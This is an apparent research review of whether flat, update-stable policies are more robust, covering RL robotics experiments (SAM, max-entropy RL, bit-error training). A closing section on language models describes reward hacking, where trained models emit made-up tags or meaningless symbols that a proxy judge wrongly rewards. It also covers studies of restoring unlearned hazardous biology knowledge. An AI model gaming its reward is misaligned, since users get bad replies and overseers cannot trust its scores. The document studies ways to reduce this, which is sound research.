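Neural networks also have one case where a change to the parameters exactly matches a change to the hardware. If a policy's last layer is linear, multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 0.9 has the same effect as wear that weakens every motor by 10%. A policy that keeps its return after this scaling will therefore also keep it with the worn motors. In *Walker2D*, the match is exact only while the requested torques stay within their limits. Measuring the post-update return distribution hardly tests this robustness, though, because ordinary updates are small and do not scale the whole layer.

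Beyond this case, the linear results apply only approximately. The stability of a linear loop, unlike that of a walking robot, does not depend on its starting state. An engineer can approximate the robot and its policy as a linear system near a given motion and calculate that system's margins, but they apply only to small deviations from that motion. The controllers in the debate also had at most 14 coefficients, and the tolerances in the table cover every combination of changes up to a given size. The LTP involves far more weights and covers only the updates that one algorithm makes to them.

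The debate suggests why a trained policy might be fragile both to parameter updates and in deployment. The optimal controller in the main example had almost no margin against a loss of gain because its design criterion did not reward one. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not directly reward a margin either, because it maximizes return in the nominal environment.

Engineers interested in both properties test them separately. *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023) reports 1,000 random changes to the parameters of an inverted pendulum on a cart and another 1,000 to the controller's parameters, and finds that the designs tolerate both reasonably well. A similar test of claim B would scale a trained policy's torques up and down until the robot fell, then compare the resulting gain margin with the policy's LTP.

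## Tests of flat policies under noise, changed physics and altered weights

In the most direct tests of claim B, researchers train policies with a method that looks for flat return landscapes, then run them with noisy actions, a heavier body or a slippery floor. None of these tests measured returns after alternative updates; at most, they measured flatness. The largest is by Lee and Yoon, who used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

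### How SAM works

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a high return. SAM looks for parameters whose return stays high after the worst small shift:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} R(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Suppose one policy has a return of 3,200, but some shift of length ρ in its weights would lower that to 1,000. Another has a return of 3,000, and no shift of that length would lower it below 2,900. Ordinary training would favor the first policy, and SAM would favor the second.

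Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so SAM assumes that the return falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient. When Lee and Yoon combine SAM with PPO, each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect data, and compute PPO's usual objective from it.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the objective at the current parameters θ.
3. Move temporarily to θ − ρ*g*/‖*g*‖, where the objective should be lower.
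4. Compute a second gradient there.
5. Go back to θ and take the real update with the second gradient.

At the top of a peak the ordinary gradient is zero, but the gradient after the detour is roughly the curvature times ρ. Steps therefore stay large on a sharp peak, which makes it hard for training to settle there, and become small on a flat one. (SHAPO, from Mani and colleagues, takes a similar detour.)

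Lee and Yoon keep the detour short, setting its length ρ to 0.008 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 0.01 for Hopper. Spread evenly over the 9,900 weights of the Walker2d policy, a shift of length 0.008 moves each weight by 0.00008. An ordinary update at their learning rate of 0.0003 can move the same weights a total distance of about 0.03, nearly four times as far. Even perfect flatness within a radius of 0.008 would therefore not guarantee that the next update preserves the return.

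### Lee and Yoon's experiment

They trained PPO with and without SAM on three simulated robots, using five random seeds and the same settings apart from ρ. They also trained two methods designed for robustness. Robust natural actor-critic (RNAC) optimizes for the worst of a set of possible transition probabilities, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains an opponent that disturbs the robot. PPO with SAM trained only in the nominal environment.

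SAM did find flatter policies. Lee and Yoon measured the largest curvature in any direction, and a second quantity based on averaging over random noise in the weights. Lower values mean a flatter landscape:

| Robot | Largest curvature, PPO | Largest curvature, with SAM | Noise-based measure, PPO | Noise-based measure, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 0.0385 | 0.00097 |
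| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 0.00034 | 0.00018 |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 0.0269 | 0.00028 |

They then ran each policy 100 times under each change. The next table gives the average return before and after three of the changes: noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 added to every action, a torso 20% heavier, and friction at 0.88 times normal.

| Change and robot | PPO | RNAC | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
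| Action noise, HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 5,484 → 2,014 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Action noise, Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Action noise, Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,147 → 652 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Heavier torso, HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 5,485 → 4,844 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| Heavier torso, Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
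| Heavier torso, Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,373 → 741 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Lower friction, HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 5,446 → 5,422 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| Lower friction, Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,653 → 679 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| Lower friction, Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,438 → 3,844 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

PPO with SAM had the highest return after each of these changes. Under action noise, the HalfCheetah policy kept 76% of its return when trained with SAM and 31% when trained without it.

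RARL lost less return than SAM in one case, the hopper with noisy actions, where RARL's return fell by 1,174 points and SAM's by 1,454. But RARL started from a lower return and kept a slightly smaller share of it (58% against 61%). On HalfCheetah with noisy actions, the two methods' losses differed by only ten points. Lee and Yoon also note that RARL did particularly well when friction was very low or very high, and that SAM did slightly worse than other methods when friction was very high.

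A fourth test added noise to the rewards during training and then ran the policies in the normal environment. Depending on the robot, SAM lost 4% to 17% of its return and PPO lost 7% to 54%. This is evidence about learning from faulty rewards, which is closer to claim A.

### Higher returns and flatter policies

SAM also raised the return in the unchanged environment, by 37% on HalfCheetah and 17% on the hopper in the action-noise test. A better policy may tolerate disturbances for reasons unrelated to flatness. Walker2d is the fairest comparison, since SAM raised the return in the unchanged environment by at most 5%. There, a heavier torso cut PPO's return from 4,957 to 782 but left SAM's intact, a difference too large for that increase to explain.

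It is less clear whether flatness explains the robustness. SAM reduced the largest curvature by 98% on HalfCheetah but by only 38% on the hopper, so if flatness were responsible, the hopper should have gained least. It did under action noise. With a heavier torso, however, the share of return that the hopper kept rose from 48% to 100%, while HalfCheetah's rose only from 80% to 95%. HalfCheetah had less to gain, though, and three robots are too few to settle the question. The noise-based measure fell by about half on the hopper, so using it instead of curvature doesn't remove the discrepancy.

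SAM also changes how well an agent learns. On the hopper, PPO needed 430,000 simulated steps to reach a return of 3,000, while PPO with SAM needed 365,000. Two studies found benefits from applying SAM to networks other than the policy, so these benefits cannot come from searching for a flat policy. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) trained policies from fixed recordings after corrupting 30% of the data. In their HalfCheetah comparison, applying SAM only to the network that estimates the value of a state raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it only to the policy lowered the score to between 22.5 and 24.3. In *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025) applied SAM only to a learned model of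 the environment, and returns rose on several sets of tasks.

In another of Lee and Yoon's tests, PPO had the same nominal return with and without SAM. It scored 500 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 200 on LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). Lee and Yoon then added noise to the network's action scores before converting them to probabilities. With SAM, return fell by 19 points on CartPole and 12 on LunarLander, compared with 36 and 25 for plain PPO. The losses were roughly half as large with SAM, which fits claim B. But noise of a fixed size has less effect when a network's action scores are far apart, so SAM might simply have produced policies that favor one action more strongly. Lee and Yoon did not report flatness for these two tasks.

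An illustration in the same paper suggests a mechanism. A simulated vehicle has to reach a goal, and the shortest path runs through a narrow gap between two obstacles. PPO takes that path and risks a collision when its actions are slightly off. With SAM, the vehicle goes around the gap and keeps a safer distance. A small change in the weights could also have steered the PPO vehicle into an obstacle, so keeping a safer distance here plausibly protects against both action errors and weight changes. Chow and colleagues' risk-averse vehicle also kept its distance from obstacles, without any search for flatness.

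Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. RARL's return on the unchanged HalfCheetah is 4,996 in the action-noise comparison and about 6,560 in the other two, while PPO's returns differ by little more than 100. Lee and Yoon also report a replication with TRPO, PPO's predecessor. Its mass and friction results are identical to PPO's, to the last digit, for all three robots. With SAM added, the TRPO and PPO results for mass and friction are also identical on Hopper and Walker2d, except for a two-point difference in one nominal return. These matches are probably a copying error, so only the action-noise results count as a replication. In those, the return on HalfCheetah fell from 4,805 to 1,502 with TRPO alone and from 5,502 to 3,975 for TRPO with SAM.

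All these comparisons are between training methods, using an average over five policies for each, so they cannot show whether the flattest of the five PPO policies was also the most tolerant, which an engineer choosing among saved policies would want to know.

### An adaptive version of SAM for walking robots

In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) started from SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), an algorithm they suspected of finding sharp peaks. SHAC trains in a differentiable simulator, which computes exactly how each action affects later rewards, while PPO has to estimate this from noisy samples. On the four-legged ant, SHAC reached higher returns than PPO under its best conditions, but its return fell faster when the researchers changed the stiffness and damping of the ant's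 contact with the ground.

They added an adaptive form of SAM that limits each weight's movement in proportion to its size, so a weight of 100 may move 100 times as far as a weight of 1. This answers the objection about rescaled networks. The two controllers in the earlier example, one with weights 1 and −0.5 and the other with weights 100 and −0.005, can reach different ranges of gains under ordinary SAM but exactly the same range under the adaptive version.

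For the test under action noise, Bochem and colleagues mixed the policy's action *a* with uniform random noise *n* between −1 and 1:

$$a'=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,n.$$

At λ = 0.1, the robot receives 90% of the intended torque plus some noise, so the test also covers weakened motors. Results are averages of 100 runs over three policies per algorithm. SHAC's return on the ant fell steeply at λ of about 0.05. With SAM, the return didn't drop this way and stayed above PPO's up to λ = 0.15. SAM also helped a humanoid robot under action noise, and both robots when the friction changed. On the humanoid, SHAC with SAM tolerated altered friction about as well as PPO.

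Unlike in Lee and Yoon's experiment, the policies that lost less return as the noise increased also earned less in the normal environment, so a higher nominal return cannot explain their tolerance. These policies were trained with a larger ρ, which also slowed learning. Because all the policies had the same sample budget, the more tolerant ones were at an earlier stage of training, perhaps with slower gaits that are harder to upset. Bochem and colleagues did not measure flatness, so their results show that this form of SAM helps but not why. The method also roughly doubled the training time, from 1,436 to 2,460 seconds for the ant and from 4,400 to 8,373 seconds for the humanoid.

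### Training with random actions

SAC's bonus for random actions is the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are, which the objective adds to the reward at each step:

$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here *p* stands for the transition probabilities and α sets the size of the bonus. This is *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which may produce tolerant policies because they have to succeed while their own actions vary.

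Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. With α = 1 and positive rewards,

$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\ \ge\ \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The left side is the worst value of the objective over a set $\tilde{\mathcal P}$ of changed environments. The right side depends only on the training environment, so raising it during training also raises a lower bound on performance in the changed environments. The proof for changed dynamics builds on a related theorem for changed rewards.

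The theorem requires the agent to train on $\bar r$, which Eysenbach and Levine call a pessimistic reward. Because $\bar r$ uses the logarithm of *r*, a fall in *r* from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it as much as a fall from 2 to 1, so very bad steps have a large effect. Its second term is larger when the next state is hard to predict. Ordinary SAC trains on *r*, so the theorem does not directly guarantee its robustness on *r*. The theorem also requires dynamics with finite entropy, which a deterministic simulator with continuous states, like the one Rahn and colleagues used, does not have.

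The set of changed environments is unusual as well. With discrete states and actions, it contains every $\tilde p$ for which the expected value of

$$d=\sum_{t}\log\sum_{a,\,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}$$

is at most ε. Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least *T* times the policy's average entropy, so more random policies have a larger budget. But *d* is not zero when nothing changes. With 20 states and 20 actions, and every transition possible, each ratio is 1, the inner sum is 400, and *d* is about 6.0 per step. Their exact formula for ε reaches 6.0 per step only if both the actions and the next states are completely random. In any other case, the training environment itself lies outside the set. The theorem therefore does not provide a zone of safety around the training environment, as one might expect. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs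 from the usual ones and that the method may not be robust in the usual sense.

Their experiments give more practical support. In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The TD3 policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In a similar task, the arm inserted a peg into a hole. Both methods coped with small shifts of the hole, but only maximum-entropy training still succeeded after the worst shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters. When the researchers moved the puck in the middle of an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus tolerated the larger disturbances.

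This mechanism differs from the one behind claim B. A policy with several routes can succeed because it does not depend on any one of them, even if each route is fragile. The benefit could disappear if an engineer switches off the randomness before deployment, since the robot would then always take the same route.

### Entropy, flatness and sensor noise

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested whether the benefit of the entropy bonus is related to flatness. They trained PPO with five different bonuses, ten times each, on two chaotic systems (the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation). The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all 50 policies for each system finished with the same objective. They then added noise to the observations and recorded the relative increase in cost.

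On the Lorenz system, tolerance increased with the bonus. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it rose up to an intermediate bonus and then fell. In both systems, less tolerant groups had a larger product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. This product limits how strongly the action can respond to the observation, so it is directly related to the effect of sensor noise, whether or not the return landscape is flat.

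The measure of flatness was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Less tolerant groups tended to have more states with a large trace. But for a policy with normally distributed actions, the trace is the squared size of the Jacobian divided by the variance of the actions. A policy that remains more random at the end of training therefore has a lower trace, even if its average actions are the same. This means the trace partly measures the effect of the entropy bonus.

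In an appendix that comes closer to claim B, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured how much each update changed the policy's action probabilities during training. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, policies trained with no bonus or the largest bonus changed most, and they tolerated less noise than those trained with intermediate bonuses. On the Lorenz system, policies trained with the two smallest bonuses changed most. Policies that changed less from one update to the next tended to tolerate more noise. However, this evidence concerns groups of policies, and it measures changes in behavior rather than in return.

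### SAC and TD3 under sensor noise

*ARCUS-H* (2026), a test suite by Karim Zinebi, provides evidence against maximum-entropy training. The first version did not test sensor noise. A later release covers 51 combinations of task and algorithm, with ten seeds each and 979,200 episodes in total. Under sensor noise, SAC "collapsed" in 92.5% of cases and TD3 in 61.0%. Zinebi attributes the difference to SAC's entropy bonus and to a smoothing step in TD3's training, but the comparison did not vary either one separately.

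A collapse in this suite means that a combined score crosses a threshold set separately for each run. As Zinebi describes it, the score includes competence, policy consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability and a change in the entropy of the actions. An algorithm that trains for high entropy could do badly on such a score without earning much less reward. Across all policies, the correlation between the stability score and the return in normal conditions was only 0.24, which accounts for 5.7% of the variance. Return in the normal environment is therefore a poor guide to this kind of stability, but that does not show that update stability would be a better one.

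The result does not contradict Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, which covers changes in dynamics and rewards but not faulty sensors. Other comparisons also disagree about SAC. In *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025), the score of SAC's best version declined smoothly from about −323,000 to −554,000 as the noise level in the test doubled, while TD3's fell to between −950,000 and −1,270,000 at the higher levels. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) rewards predictable behavior instead of randomness. On six walking and running tasks, the resulting policies tolerated changed mass, noisy actions and slight sensor noise better than the policies they were compared with. These results do not support a general ranking of algorithms by robustness. The penalty on sensitive dynamics that Young and Pugeault tested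 is another way to make policies tolerate sensor noise.

### Bit errors and rounding

Of the perturbations a policy can face in deployment, damage to its weights is the most similar to a parameter update. When a drone's processor runs at low voltage to save energy, some bits in its memory fail, and at a given voltage the same bits fail every time.

*BERRY* trains a navigation policy to tolerate such errors. Each training step computes one gradient at the normal weights and another after random bit flips, then updates the normal weights with both. This is similar to SAM, except that the shift is random instead of the worst one. The researchers tested the result with 500 patterns of errors:

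| Share of bits with errors | Success rate, ordinary training | Success rate, *BERRY* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 74.8% |

The network has 1.1 megabytes of parameters, or about nine million bits, so an error rate of 1% corresponds to nearly 90,000 wrong bits. The two policies perform almost equally well without errors, so nominal success rate cannot explain why one succeeds only one time in three at the highest error rate while the other succeeds three times in four. Running the tolerant policy at 77% of the lowest voltage that is normally free of errors reduced its success rate by less than one percentage point and cut the energy per flight by 15.6%.

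*BERRY* trained policies with the same kind of error they later faced in testing, so it is evidence that training can make policies tolerate altered weights. It does not show whether a low LTP would predict that tolerance. If an 8-bit weight can range from −1 to 1, flipping its least significant bit changes it by about 0.008 and flipping its most significant bit changes it by 1, while one of Rahn and colleagues' updates changes a weight by at most about 0.0003. A policy could therefore survive every such update and still fail after a few bit flips.

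Rounding, or *quantization*, is a milder change. Engineers store weights with fewer bits so that a policy fits on a small chip. Rounding to 8 bits over the same range moves each weight by up to 0.004, about 13 times as much as an update. *BitRL* (2026), which uses networks whose weights take only three values, treats rounding formally as a shift in the parameters. If rounding changes the weights by at most a fraction $\epsilon_Q$ of their overall length ‖θ‖, then the network's internal representation changes by at most

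$$L_f\,\epsilon_Q\,\|\theta\|,$$

where $L_f$ limits how strongly the representation depends on the weights. How much return the policy loses still depends on how the return responds to that change. Since rounding errors do not follow a training gradient, flatness under random noise should predict this loss better than the LTP does.

*Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) trained controllers with rounding built in, then added noise to their observations. With ten policies per task, the rounded controllers matched or exceeded full-precision ones at higher noise levels. We would expect this result from claim B if training with rounded weights also makes a policy's landscape flatter. The paper's explanation is instead that the controllers also round their inputs, so small noise often has no effect, and when noise does change the rounded input, the policy has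 already learned to cope with such jumps.

### Comparing policies with equal returns

No published study appears to have ranked policies with equal returns by LTP or flatness and then tested them in changed environments. A few studies have altered both the weights and the environment, but at the level of algorithms or individual weights.

*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or parameters and measured the spread of the resulting returns. Evolution strategies, which had the widest neighborhoods in the experiments of Nisioti and colleagues, produced a smaller spread than SAC in every case. The ranking was similar for noise in the parameters and noise from outside, which fits claim B. But each policy had trained with the same noise it faced in the test, so none of the disturbances was new to it.

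ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO policies for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah in two ways. They set weights to zero according to their size, and they changed the observations in the direction that most reduces the policy's confidence in its action. Removing small weights did great harm on all three robots. Removing large ones sometimes improved the return, so a policy can sit at a point where some large changes to its weights are beneficial. Under the attack on the observations, HalfCheetah kept about 1,500 of its 2,500 points even at the highest strength, while the hopper fell to almost nothing at a quarter of that strength. The purpose of the study was to classify weights as fragile or robust. With one kind of policy on three different robots, it cannot show whether policies that tolerate missing weights also tolerate false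 observations.

Matching by return matters because policies that start from different levels can rank differently depending on whether robustness is measured by the share of return they keep or the return they still achieve. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), the agents with the highest returns also lost the largest share under sensor noise. The best agent, LZ-SAC, fell to 28% of its normal return, a larger relative loss than that of two weaker agents, but it still had the highest return at every noise level.

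Steadier training also does not always mean greater tolerance to noise. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) compares plain TD3 with a version designed to allow for errors in the gradient of its value estimates. Over ten seeds, the modified version learned far more steadily. With noise added to the motors, however, the average return of plain TD3 fell slightly less.

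## The same question in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and reinforcement learning rewards the finished reply. Further training of a finished model on new data is called *fine-tuning*. The closest equivalent of a slippery floor is an unfamiliar prompt.

Language models also have a problem with the reward. Developers have no formula for a good reply, so they train on a proxy reward, and a model can learn to produce replies that score well without being good, which is called *reward hacking*. This falls outside claim B as defined earlier, but users still get the bad replies.

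### Fine-tuning and rounding

The evidence mildly favors claim A. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a short phase of SAM before fine-tuning reduced forgetting in a billion-parameter model when it was fine-tuned on two mathematics datasets and a set of general instructions, but not on a music dataset. The SAM phase also reduced the performance lost when the model's weights were rounded to four bits.

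*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found that sharpness-aware training only slightly reduced the damage from rounding. Rounding a 70-million-parameter model to four bits raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 11.0% after training with the Muon optimizer and by 10.2% with a sharpness-aware version of Muon. The choice of optimizer mattered more, with perplexity rising by up to 14.6%.

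Local flatness may also not capture all of the risk from weight updates. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights the longer they pretrain, and that curvature explains only part of this. For large enough changes, the loss rises faster than the curvature predicts.

### Penalizing steep gradients

The usual defense against reward hacking is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's replies and the original model's. This keeps the model close to its starting point but also limits what it can learn. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the gradient of the expected proxy reward $J$:

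$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Noisy updates keep pushing the model off the top of a peak. On a sharp peak, even a small push moves it onto a steep slope, so the penalty favors flat peaks. Computing the penalty requires a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, as in SAM. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

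The theory described earlier predicts that the proxy is more accurate around a flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. They followed one training run and measured how much reward the model lost under 32 random shifts of its weights. As the gradient shrank, this loss and the proxy's error on the model's current replies also shrank. All three could change together just because training proceeds, so comparing separately trained models with equal rewards would give stronger evidence.

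They then compared the penalties on small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The first three rows give the percentage of replies that beat a reference reply, and the others give accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Task | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Following instructions | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
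| Following instructions | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, a rule checks answers | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, a rule checks answers | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, a language model judges answers | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, a language model judges answers | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row of the table. The results with a language model as judge are the clearest evidence about reward hacking. Without a penalty, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The smaller model learned to add brackets and made-up tags that the judge wrongly rewarded, and the judge's scores kept rising after true accuracy had peaked. The gradient grew as the reward hacking began.

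On the instruction task, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test could not reveal flaws that this model misses.

Ackermann and colleagues also say that the gradient penalty stops the model from focusing on easy questions, which is less convincing. The penalty raised accuracy on harder mathematics problems from 54.8% to 57.6%. As that explanation would predict, accuracy without the penalty fell after step 250 in four of five difficulty groups and rose only in the easiest. But the largest fall, 2.3 points, was in the second-easiest group, and the smallest was in the hardest.

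All the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the experiments show that flat models tolerate a faulty reward, but not how they handle unfamiliar prompts. The same limit probably applies to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), which reports less reward hacking in image generators after smoothing the reward over small changes to the image and the parameters.

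### Keeping rare solutions

*Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to tasks where a program can check the answer, which leaves less room for hacking. It addresses a different problem, which is that training on checked answers makes a model more accurate on its first attempt but narrows the range of solutions it produces. As a result, the original model can solve more problems than the trained one when both are given enough attempts.

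The base algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Flat-RLVR* takes a SAM step only once every few updates, so training takes almost no extra time. The main experiments trained two small models on 7,500 math problems and tested them on five other problem sets. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@256 is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO.

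| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, without → with SAM | Pass@256, without → with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 6.5 → 6.5 | 48.4 → 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DAPO | 6.7 → 6.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CISPO | 6.7 → 6.6 | 47.4 → 48.7 |

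Pass@256 rose in all six comparisons, but with three seeds each, the 95% intervals overlapped every time. The trade-off was larger on a programming task, where SAM raised Pass@256 from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered Pass@1 from 56.7% to 54.5%.

These results measure a model's capability on problems like those it trained on. Another result is relevant to claim A because it shows how much earlier ability survives training. After GRPO, the Qwen model could no longer solve 6.3% of the test problems it could solve before, compared with 2.8% with SAM.

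Only one result directly concerns robustness. Random noise in the weights raised the training loss by 0.44 after GRPO and by 0.06 with SAM. The smaller increase confirms that SAM found a flatter region, but the main experiments did not test whether the flatter model performs better on a new kind of prompt.

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, also report gains in capability. They give less weight to tokens likely to cause large gradients, and a three-billion-parameter model's score on logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63.

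### Are hacks more brittle than honest work?

Favoring flat solutions can reduce reward hacking only if hacks are more sensitive to weight changes than honest solutions are. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, one participant suggested that evolution strategies might hack less because they end up in wider basins, since a narrow peak adds little to the average reward of the randomly altered models they try. Another participant doubted that hacks are more sensitive, arguing that nothing in the reward separates them from other successful strategies, so there is no reason to expect a simple property like sensitivity to weight changes to distinguish them.

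For example, a judge might prefer long, confident replies. A model could probably still write such replies after almost any small change to its weights, while a correct proof might fail if one step went wrong. The hack would then be at the flatter peak, and a preference for flatness would encourage it. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward that behaves this way.

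Some evidence from robotics supports the idea of wider basins. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), humanoid walkers trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes to their weights better than those trained with policy gradients.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on reward hacking in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward for conciseness alone. With little or no KL penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty, and they achieved a comparable reward.

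Qiu and colleagues suggest that few parameter settings near a hacked solution usually score well, but they did not measure this. They also suggest that GRPO has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward, because it samples every token at random. Evolution strategies may avoid the hack because they never find it, regardless of how flat the landscape around it is.

A later comparison casts doubt on the idea that the two methods reach different basins. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used each method to train a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row. Mixtures of the two final models' weights worked about as well as the models themselves.

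Evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO, and nearly all of that movement was random. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for the distance a pure random walk would cover. With their settings, it gives about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

This drift had side effects. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO, while a test of instruction following showed the opposite pattern. The study weakens one explanation for Qiu and colleagues' result, but it does not contradict the result itself because it did not examine reward hacking.

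The skeptic on LessWrong also proposed a direct test, comparing how the reward varies around solutions that hack with how it varies around solutions that don't. No published study appears to have done this for models with equal rewards. The growing gradient that Ackermann and colleagues saw is the closest evidence so far, and it suggests that at least some hacks are brittle.

### Changed weights and changed inputs

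Research on *unlearning*, training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, comes closer to a direct test of claim B than most robotics studies do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of one language model that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They measured how much of the knowledge returned under five kinds of changed input and six kinds of change to the weights or internal signals.

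Models that were more stable under some kinds of internal change, including ordinary further training, also tended to be more stable under changed inputs. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 tests. The correlations were weaker for a separate set of inputs that most of the researchers had not seen.

In 64 of the 65 models, retraining to restore the knowledge recovered at least as much of it as the most effective changed input did. A model that withstands such retraining would therefore probably withstand changed inputs too, and claim B depends on an inference in this direction. But the retraining succeeded against every method that left the model generally useful, so in practice the amount it recovers is often too high to be an informative upper limit on what changed inputs could recover.

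The 65 models were also not independent, since all came from the same original model and almost all were successive checkpoints from eight training methods. A checkpoint that has unlearned little has little to regain in any test, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving such checkpoints less weight. They found no clear correlation in a second experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, which they attribute to the small number of models.

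Interventions give better evidence of causation than correlations do. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied SAM and other smoothing methods during unlearning. The resulting models were harder to retrain on the removed knowledge and more resistant to adversarial prompts. This supports a causal version of claim B for one narrow kind of failure. But the link is not reliable. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that models protected against harmful fine-tuning could still fail without any fine-tuning.

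### What differs from control

The strongest theoretical reason to expect claim B in robots is that physical dynamics can magnify small errors. This doesn't apply directly to a language model answering a question, which has no physical dynamics. The closest equivalent is that each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of a reply. But the bounds of Wang and colleagues assume continuous states and do not carry over to tokens.

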